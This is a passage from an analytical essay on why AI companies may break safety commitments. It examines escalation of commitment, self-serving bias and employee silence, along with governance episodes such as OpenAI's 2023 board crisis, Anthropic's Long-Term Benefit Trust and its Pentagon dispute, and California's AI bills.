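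Both reports show haste but offer little evidence of impaired judgement. OpenAI's leaders chose the date for GPT-4o well in advance, and the Financial Times' sources attributed the later haste to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. If leaders shorten tests after calm reflection, stress does not explain their decision, although it may impair the judgement of the testers who then have to hurry. No published experiment appears to have measured how stress or haste affects decisions to release AI models. Researchers could run one by giving safety staff at several developers the same test results and randomly assigned deadlines, then comparing their recommendations.

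OpenAI took one precaution in 2024 that the research on stress would support. In April, weeks before the launch of GPT-4o, the Preparedness team and senior executives agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. Nobody would then have had to choose in the final hours between releasing a doubtful model and cancelling the launch. But the plan still depended on one week of testing to find the problem. With GPT-4, testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

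## The view that people justify going on and stop objecting

A slower process might explain OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o better than stress and groupthink, which explain them poorly. On this view, people with a stake in a project come to believe over months or years that carrying on is right, while colleagues who doubt it stop objecting or leave. When the time comes to keep a safety promise, those who remain can give sincere reasons for not keeping it.

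If this is what goes wrong at Larkfield, a night's sleep will not change the chief executive's convictions. A successor who had no part in the project might hold the model back, despite seeing the same test results and facing the same rivals. If competition were the cause, the successor would release it too.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they have already chosen it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and others learned that an earlier executive had made the choice. All the students then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. They then divided another $20 million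 between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing course they chose themselves in order to justify their choice.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people and found only partial support. Their participants gave the division that had received the first investment these average amounts, in millions of dollars:

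| | Participant chose it | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| It then did well | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| It then did badly | 8.4 | 7.0 |

People favoured their own choice, but after bad news they moved most of the money elsewhere, whereas Staw's students had put more into theirs. An earlier attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects.

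The wider literature gives Staw more support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, it found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. But most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that almost none test the effect of responsibility when the consequences are real.

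*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments in Germany that suggest how the bias works. People responsible for a failing investment looked for information as even-handedly as anyone else, but they judged the information in favour of continuing to be better than the information against it. Larkfield's chief executive might therefore ask for every test result, read them all, and find more faults in the alarming ones. Giving her more information would do little to correct the bias.

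Some people also carry on because others reward them for it. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports experiments in which observers considered people more trustworthy if they escalated their commitment, and entrusted them with 29% more money. An executive who cancels a project may lose investors' confidence even if cancelling was right.

Organisations can reduce escalation by having someone else make the later decisions. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support for this in a working organisation. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that a bank's lending decisions showed less escalation when the bank changed the decision-maker or monitored decisions more closely. But some lenders avoided the extra scrutiny by declining to record that a borrower had become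 riskier, and then lent that borrower more. Staff at an AI company could similarly avoid a review by judging a model to be just below the threshold that triggers one.

The theory fits AI developers imperfectly. Staw's students received bad news about the profits they were trying to increase. At a successful AI company, alarming test results come alongside excellent sales, so few people there would say that the project is failing. Executives have also publicly committed to their safety policies, and the same need for self-justification should make them stick to them. The theory does not predict which commitment will win, although a company that has spent billions on computing power and very little on its safety policy has more to justify in its AI development than in its policy.

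### Self-serving judgement

People can also misjudge evidence because they would benefit from a particular answer, whether or not they have spent anything. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues studied this in bargaining experiments. Pairs of students read the same documents from a real $100,000 lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist against a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they negotiated a settlement, losing more real money to legal costs the longer they took. Beforehand, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. The motorcyclists' guesses were still about $14,500 higher on average than the drivers'.

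In a later version, only 6% of pairs who learned their roles after reading the documents failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. The bias therefore arose mainly while people were reading. Warning participants about it did not help, because they expected it to affect their opponents. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case did help, cutting failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

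Auditors are closer to AI safety testers, since both are supposed to judge impartially something their employer or client wants to pass. In 2010 Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman published experiments in which people assessed a company on behalf of a buyer or a seller. Their judgements leaned towards the side they worked for, even when the experimenters paid them to be accurate. Their private judgements were similar to their public ones, which suggests they believed what they reported. Moore, Bazerman and Loewenstein had earlier described a test of 139 professional auditors. Those who imagined the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

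Larkfield's testers may have to decide whether an uncertain result close to the threshold counts as below it. These experiments suggest that testers who own shares in the company will tend to say yes and believe it. Disclosing the shares or punishing dishonesty would not remove the bias. An outside evaluator whom Larkfield can replace would have a similar problem. Exact thresholds leave less room for self-serving judgement, although someone still has to decide whether the test was good enough.

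### Ethical fading

People making a decision sometimes stop seeing that it has an ethical side, which Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called ethical fading in 2004. They thought people deceive themselves partly through language, such as by saying "collateral damage" instead of "dead civilians", and partly through repetition, because each small step makes the next seem normal. The second mechanism resembles the normalisation of deviance, but Tenbrunsel and Messick apply it to how people see their own conduct rather than to an organisation's standards.

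Their best-known experiment, from 1999, tested how penalties affect cooperation. Participants managed imaginary factories in an industry that had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean polluted air, and each decided whether to keep the agreement. Those who faced a small fine and a small chance of inspection kept it less often than those who faced no penalty. They tended to see the choice as a business decision and weighed the fine against the savings, while participants with no penalty were more likely to see it as an ethical one. A large fine that was likely to be imposed restored cooperation, because keeping the agreement then made business sense.

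A study of ten day-care centres in Haifa by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found something similar outside the laboratory. When six of the centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, about twice as many parents came late.

California's fine could be a weak penalty of this kind, since it is tiny compared with what Larkfield would lose by waiting. If Larkfield's managers had felt bound by their promise, the law might lead them to treat breaking it as an affordable expense. But prosecutors can also damage a company's reputation, and a legal duty may strengthen the position of staff who want to keep the promise. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger among AI developers.

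Moral licensing is the related idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. The evidence for it is poor, though it would explain why some companies publish a safety policy and then take more risks. Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated one well-known experiment three times in 2014 without finding the effect, and in 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott concluded that selective publication had inflated the average result.

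### Why employees keep quiet

Self-justification would do less harm if colleagues objected. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Many also worried about damaging relationships, or thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fewer cited fear of losing a job or a promotion.

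The sample was small, and the concerns included ordinary grievances about pay or an incompetent manager, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people hide a serious danger. The reasons still matter for AI companies, because a rule against dismissing whistleblowers addresses retaliation but doesn't help an engineer who fears that colleagues will no longer want to work with them.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety learned more and performed better. In earlier research on hospital units, she expected well-run units to make fewer medication errors but found that they reported more, most likely because their nurses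 felt free to report them.

This complicates comparisons between AI companies. A developer whose staff argue in public may have a worse safety culture than one whose staff stay quiet, or it may be more open to dissent. What happened to the staff who spoke out would show which explanation is right.

### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group criticising Google's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing her message to the group. Gebru says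 she did not resign and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for approval only a day before its deadline and had ignored research showing how companies could reduce the harms it described. Gebru's supporters replied that Google did not usually apply its review rules so strictly. Even if Dean was right about the paper, other staff could see that a dispute over inconvenient research had ended with the researcher's departure. More than 2,000 Google employees still signed a protest. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence about Gebru's treatment.

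OpenAI restricted criticism more directly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI policy and forecasting researcher, refused, believing that it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

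Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and removed them from its standard papers. Until then, outsiders could learn very little from the silence of the many former employees who had not criticised the company. Their silence is better evidence now, although those who still own shares have a reason to avoid criticism that could lower the price.

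In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many dangers of AI are legal. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks.

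### Resignations as evidence

Several people left in public protest in early 2026, for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the company. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared advertising revenue would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided, and wrote that it seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robot hardware, left over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

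Sharma's letter comes closest to describing the process this view proposes, but he gave no example of a promise Anthropic had broken. Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to particular business decisions, which the leaders may have made after hearing every objection. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained more generally that safety had come second to products.

A resignation that costs someone a large sum is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose that, among companies with a hundred safety researchers, a careless one has a 90% chance of at least one public protest resignation in a year and a careful one has a 60% chance, because somebody among a hundred people is likely to disagree strongly. An observer who initially thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should put the chance that it is careless at 60% after one resignation.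 A specific claim that others can check, such as the number of days allowed for a test, should change the observer's estimate much more.

Departures also change the balance of opinion among those who stay. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations grow more uniform because people join and stay in places that suit them. If 40 of Larkfield's 100 researchers think the company is moving too fast, and each year 25% of these doubters leave but only 5% of the others do, the doubters' share falls from 40% to about 25% in three years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain have fewer allies in meetings. Recruits who like the company's direction would speed this up.

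Departures affect the industry less than they affect a single company, because people who leave may take their caution elsewhere. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Employees at AI companies still speak up after years of departures, judging by how many signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, although signing a letter that one's own chief executive has signed takes less courage than opposing the chief executive.

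### Convenient arguments and sound ones

The same suspicion applies to critics of AI companies. A researcher who has warned of catastrophe for a decade has a reputation that depends on the warning, and one who gave up a fortune to resign has a strong motive to believe that resigning was right. In Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, both sides were prone to the bias. The theory can also become impossible to refute if its supporters treat agreement among staff as self-deception, silence as fear and protest as confirmation.

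A convenient belief may still be true. Many people at AI companies say that it is better for them to build powerful AI than for someone less careful to do so. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a rival that took its place would build one with a 10% chance. Larkfield then halves the danger by staying. But if competition makes both companies hurry, Larkfield's model might have an 8% chance, while the rival alone would have taken its time and built one with a 6% chance. In that case, Larkfield adds to the danger by staying. The argument depends on what the rival would do if Larkfield left, and studying the motives of Larkfield's staff cannot settle that.

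Better evidence would come from people who have nothing to gain. Larkfield could send its test results to outside experts and to its own staff, telling half of each group that the model was Larkfield's and the other half that it was a rival's. If only the staff judged the results more leniently when told the model was Larkfield's, self-interest would be the likely reason. An argument is also more credible if it sometimes leads to expensive conclusions, as OpenAI says its reasoning did when it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra.

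People can also say in advance what would change their minds. Larkfield's staff might write down in January that "better us" would stop being true if a rival installed equally good filters and admitted independent evaluators. If a rival does both by September and the staff find a new reason to continue, the old reason probably wasn't why they kept going.

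## The view that safety bodies lack power over owners, funders and customers

Staff who judge the evidence fairly and speak up still cannot hold back a model without a board, committee or trust that has the authority to do it. Many people who have studied AI companies, and some who have helped to run them, think such bodies give way because the people they are meant to restrain control the bodies' money, staff or legal standing. Directors may see a danger clearly and have the right to act, but find that acting would wreck the organisation they govern.

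### Resource dependence

This view rests on resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere (Davis and Cobb, *Resource Dependence Theory*, 2009). Dependence can be mutual. General Motors needed Fisher Body because few others could make car bodies in the numbers it required, and Fisher needed General Motors because General Motors was by far the biggest buyer.

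Suppose the charter of Larkfield, an AI company, lets a three-person safety board stop any release, and the board stops one. Larkfield rents its computing power from a cloud company that also owns a fifth of its shares. The cloud company says it will end the contract in three months unless the release goes ahead. If another supplier could take over within a month, the board could ignore the threat. If no other supplier could take over for eighteen months, Larkfield would go bankrupt first, so the board could not realistically hold out, even though its legal right to stop the release is the same in both cases.

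Managers can reduce their dependence by finding more suppliers, forming alliances, or offering a powerful outsider a seat on their own board, which gains support but gives up some independence. But these tactics serve managers who want more freedom. If Larkfield had five cloud suppliers, its chief executive would be harder for anyone to restrain, including the safety board.

The theory is better established as a way of thinking about power than as a source of exact predictions. Davis and Cobb note that its early tests compared whole industries instead of individual firms. One test found patterns in how often competitors shared directors, although American law had banned the practice since 1914, probably because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug companies with soap makers. *More than a Metaphor* (2013) discusses Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little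 more than an "appealing metaphor".

### A mission and a business in one organisation

AI developers with a public mission also have conflict between staff who care most about the mission and staff who care most about the business. Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado studied the same kind of conflict in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), which compares two Bolivian lenders, Banco Solidario and Caja Los Andes. Both grew out of charities and made small loans to poor people on commercial terms.

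Banco Solidario hired people with experience in either banking or social work. The two groups came to distrust each other, and their conflict eventually damaged the bank. Los Andes mostly hired graduates with little work experience, trained them itself, and emphasised doing the job well over debating its purpose. It had far less conflict and grew steadily. Battilana and Dorado concluded that such organisations need a common identity that balances their commercial and social aims.

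An AI developer could copy the hiring policy, but it has a harder conflict to manage. A microlender serves its mission by making sound loans, which earn it interest, whereas a developer may have to give up revenue to serve its mission. Staff with a strong common identity may also unite against a board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up for-profit subsidiaries in which investors and employees could hold stakes, but it left the nonprofit's board in charge. Investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to a hundred times their investment, which OpenAI advised them to view "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and typically only a director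 or a state attorney general could sue to enforce it.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen quote the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

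Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025), investors were pulling out of share purchases and considering revaluing the shares at zero. On Sunday night the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too.

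On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They claimed in it that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports that more than 90% of staff threatened to quit. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

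Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft soon received a non-voting seat, the kind of concession Pfeffer and Salancik had described. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

No court overturned the directors' decision, and nobody seriously disputed their right to make it. But the directors could not force 700 people to keep working for them, or Microsoft to keep supplying computing power on good terms. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

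The offer of jobs also made the directors' last resort useless. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, most of the staff could have continued similar research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had reason to reinstate him, because that kept the research inside an organisation that a nonprofit board still governed.

### Employees and suppliers with a stake in profits

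*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies with many shareholders lose their social purpose. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder would prefer the company to stay clean but accepts the money, knowing that one vote will not decide the outcome. Boards that want to avoid a takeover adopt the profitable, dirtier strategy themselves.

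OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders of this kind, but the Harvard article argues that these were the wrong people to guard against. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers, and sometimes suppliers, with a share of future profits. The article calls these people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in the year or so to February 2024, so its staff had a great deal to lose.

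The article suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen, though it notes that someone would have to measure safety and that shares that vest after three years do little to discourage work whose dangers appear after ten. It also suggests borrowing money cheaply from lenders who would receive shares if the company abandoned its mission. The company could then pay employees in cash, but few investors are likely to lend on such terms.

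All this is plausible, though the article is explicit that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees may also have signed because they admired Altman, disliked the lack of explanation or did not want to be the only person on their team to refuse. Nobody has separated the effects of these motives from that of the financial one.

Toner and McCauley (2024) called for regulation in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. They had joined OpenAI hoping that its structure could be a model for others, but their experience convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They know the events first-hand, though they also have an interest in blaming the structure instead of their own handling of the dismissal.

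### The case against the directors

The directors' critics think that a competent board with the same powers would have won. The four directors dismissed a popular chief executive without warning, gave staff a vague reason and had no permanent successor ready. Shear, whom they had just appointed, wrote publicly that the board had handled the process "very badly". IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that the company was at the mercy of four people who answered to nobody and had hardly explained themselves. If the critics are right, the board failed because of how it acted, and other boards can avoid this by preparing better.

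Toner later replied that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Altman had already tried to remove her from the board after she co-wrote a research paper that criticised OpenAI's safety practices. If her account is accurate, the board's weakness helps to explain its conduct. The directors could not consult the staff without alerting Altman, and they lost the staff's support by acting without consulting them. The need for secrecy doesn't explain why the directors stayed vague after the announcement, when Altman already knew and the staff were asking for reasons.

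It is also doubtful that the dispute was about safety in the narrow sense. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed a review for the new board. OpenAI published only a summary, which said the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to the summary, the review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make his candour a safety matter. Either way, the crisis shows that a board could not remove a chief executive, but not what would have happened if the board had tried to stop a dangerous release and had test results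 to justify it.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received a large stake but lost control. The Elysian reports that in April 2025 former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined nonprofits and law firms in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

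OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed the old cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

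The Foundation therefore has much the same legal power as the board that failed in 2023. At first, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, which makes open conflict between the two boards unlikely and independent judgement harder. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft for computing power, but its staff could still leave.

State officials had more success than the directors because OpenAI needed them not to object, and they did not need OpenAI's staff or money. Resource dependence theory would predict this. Their success also suggests that a safety body has a better chance if somebody outside the company can enforce its rights.

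### Google's ethics council

Google cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council before the council had met or come into conflict with management. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019, with eight outside members who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of the company's AI work. They could advise but not veto anything. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended.

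The council depended on Google for its existence, so Google could end it with a short statement. But no investor or customer had demanded this, and the employees who protested had no obvious financial motive. Their protest fits the general theory, in which people with scarce skills have power, better than it fits the Harvard article's emphasis on profit. Google might have prevented the protest by consulting staff before choosing the members, and better preparation might have helped in the OpenAI case too.

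### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the pressure came from a customer. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and on 3 March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to forbid its contractors to use Claude in their Pentagon work.

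Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck one down as unlawful and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as covering suppliers with no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge did not. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by 20 November Morse (2026) had predicted in Lawfare that it would.

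Anthropic kept its limits throughout, so this case meets the strict definition of a promise kept under pressure. Resource dependence helps to explain how it could do so. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi. Anthropic claims wider losses of billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed this. Even so, investors put $81.3 billion into the company when it listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, with the second designation still in force.

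The Pentagon did not depend on Anthropic either, since it could buy from competitors and made an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal limited the Pentagon's use of Claude, but not necessarily its use of other AI. The company's leaders also supported the limits, so no safety body had to overrule anyone. A developer that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon, or whose chief executive wanted the contract, would be a much harder test of a safety body's power.

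### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to give a safety-minded body lasting power through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the Trust as a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects could vote to do so.

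The seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. From his reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust is therefore well protected against outside investors but less so against founders and employees, the same groups that defeated OpenAI's board. By his count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it did not urgently need new investors. But it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which it could pay for only if revenue kept growing.

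The Trust's power to appoint a majority of the board has not always given it a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty, and that Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have decided the vote.

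Outsiders also cannot read the agreement that governs the Trust. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard article points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but are unlikely to sue those who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that self-appointed guardians of a mission can harm both the investors and the mission, as it argues the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's did.

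So far, the Trust's only publicly known use of its power has been to choose directors. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or of its directors blocking a management decision. The Trust was in place when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, and outsiders do not know whether any trustee objected.

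### Conflicts that never become public

The OpenAI board had the legal right to decide and still lost, so such a right is not always enough. Employees were decisive at OpenAI in 2023 and at Google, which counts against the assumption that investors are the main threat. Four disputes at three companies are too few to show how often safety bodies give way.

Open conflicts are a poor guide to how power works, because people tend to avoid fights they expect to lose. Suppose Larkfield's managers want to release ten models a year, and its safety board considers three of them too dangerous. If the board is strong, the managers hold those three back without being told. If it is weak, the directors approve all ten, because refusing would only get them removed. Outsiders see no dispute in either case. A public fight happens mainly when one side misjudges the other's strength, as OpenAI's directors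 seem to have done.

The same uncertainty applies to good outcomes. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra in 2026, but its account doesn't make clear whether the Safety and Security Committee insisted on this or the executives had already decided to do it. To find out, researchers would need the minutes of board and committee meetings and a record of the releases that managers proposed and then withdrew.

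## The view that political support for AI safety is too divided to last

State officials restrained OpenAI when its own directors could not, and a law can bind every developer at once, so that no company loses customers to less careful rivals. But governments have retreated too. Since 2024, California's governor has vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a much narrower one, the European Union has postponed a large part of its AI Act, and a series of summits that first focused on catastrophic risk has shifted to investment and development.

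A political explanation for these retreats is that laws and international agreements need a coalition that lasts after public alarm fades. Voters soon turn to other worries, while the few well-organised firms that bear the costs remain opposed. People who want AI to be safer also disagree about which dangers matter most and who should make the rules. If this is right, most voters can favour a safety law for years without it passing.

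### Alarm and boredom

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about most American "crises" follows a cycle of its own and says little about whether conditions have changed. He described five stages:

1. Specialists know about a problem, but the public does not.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They learn what a solution would cost and how many people benefit from the causes of the problem.
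4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs expected public attention to a problem to fade when most people do not suffer from it, when many or powerful people benefit from its causes, and when it soon stops being exciting. AI catastrophes meet the first two conditions, since nobody has yet lived through one and millions of people like the products. They meet the third less well, because developers keep releasing new products.

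Some of the gains can last, because agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm often outlast it. Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985) found that government organisations were usually most active in a policy area when public concern peaked or soon after. Supporters of a safety law may therefore have little time to pass it, but they need less public attention later if the law creates a body with its own staff and budget.

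### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law costs five developers $20 million a year each, and prevents harm worth $5 a year to each of a state's 40 million residents. The law is worth having, because it brings $200 million in benefits a year at a cost of $100 million. But a developer that could get the law repealed would gain by spending up to $20 million a year to do it. A resident has $5 a year at stake, knows that her donation would not change the outcome, and gets the protection whether she donates or not. So most residents will do nothing, even if all of them support the law.

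The argument is too simple for AI in some ways. Foundations and volunteers support safety advocacy although they gain little from it personally. Developers do not all want the same thing, and there are also concentrated interests on the other side. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and other entrenched groups, which could try to influence a regulator for their own reasons. Industry may also shape a law instead of defeating it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who know little about AI seek advice from the dominant technology companies, which know the most about it.

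### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. A new state board would have overseen them.

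Wiener softened the bill that August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The changes did not win over the industry. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition. The bill also lost the support of some advocates. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) explained why their group, the Transparency Coalition, had turned against it. They now thought lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog", and the bill had never covered training data, their main concern.

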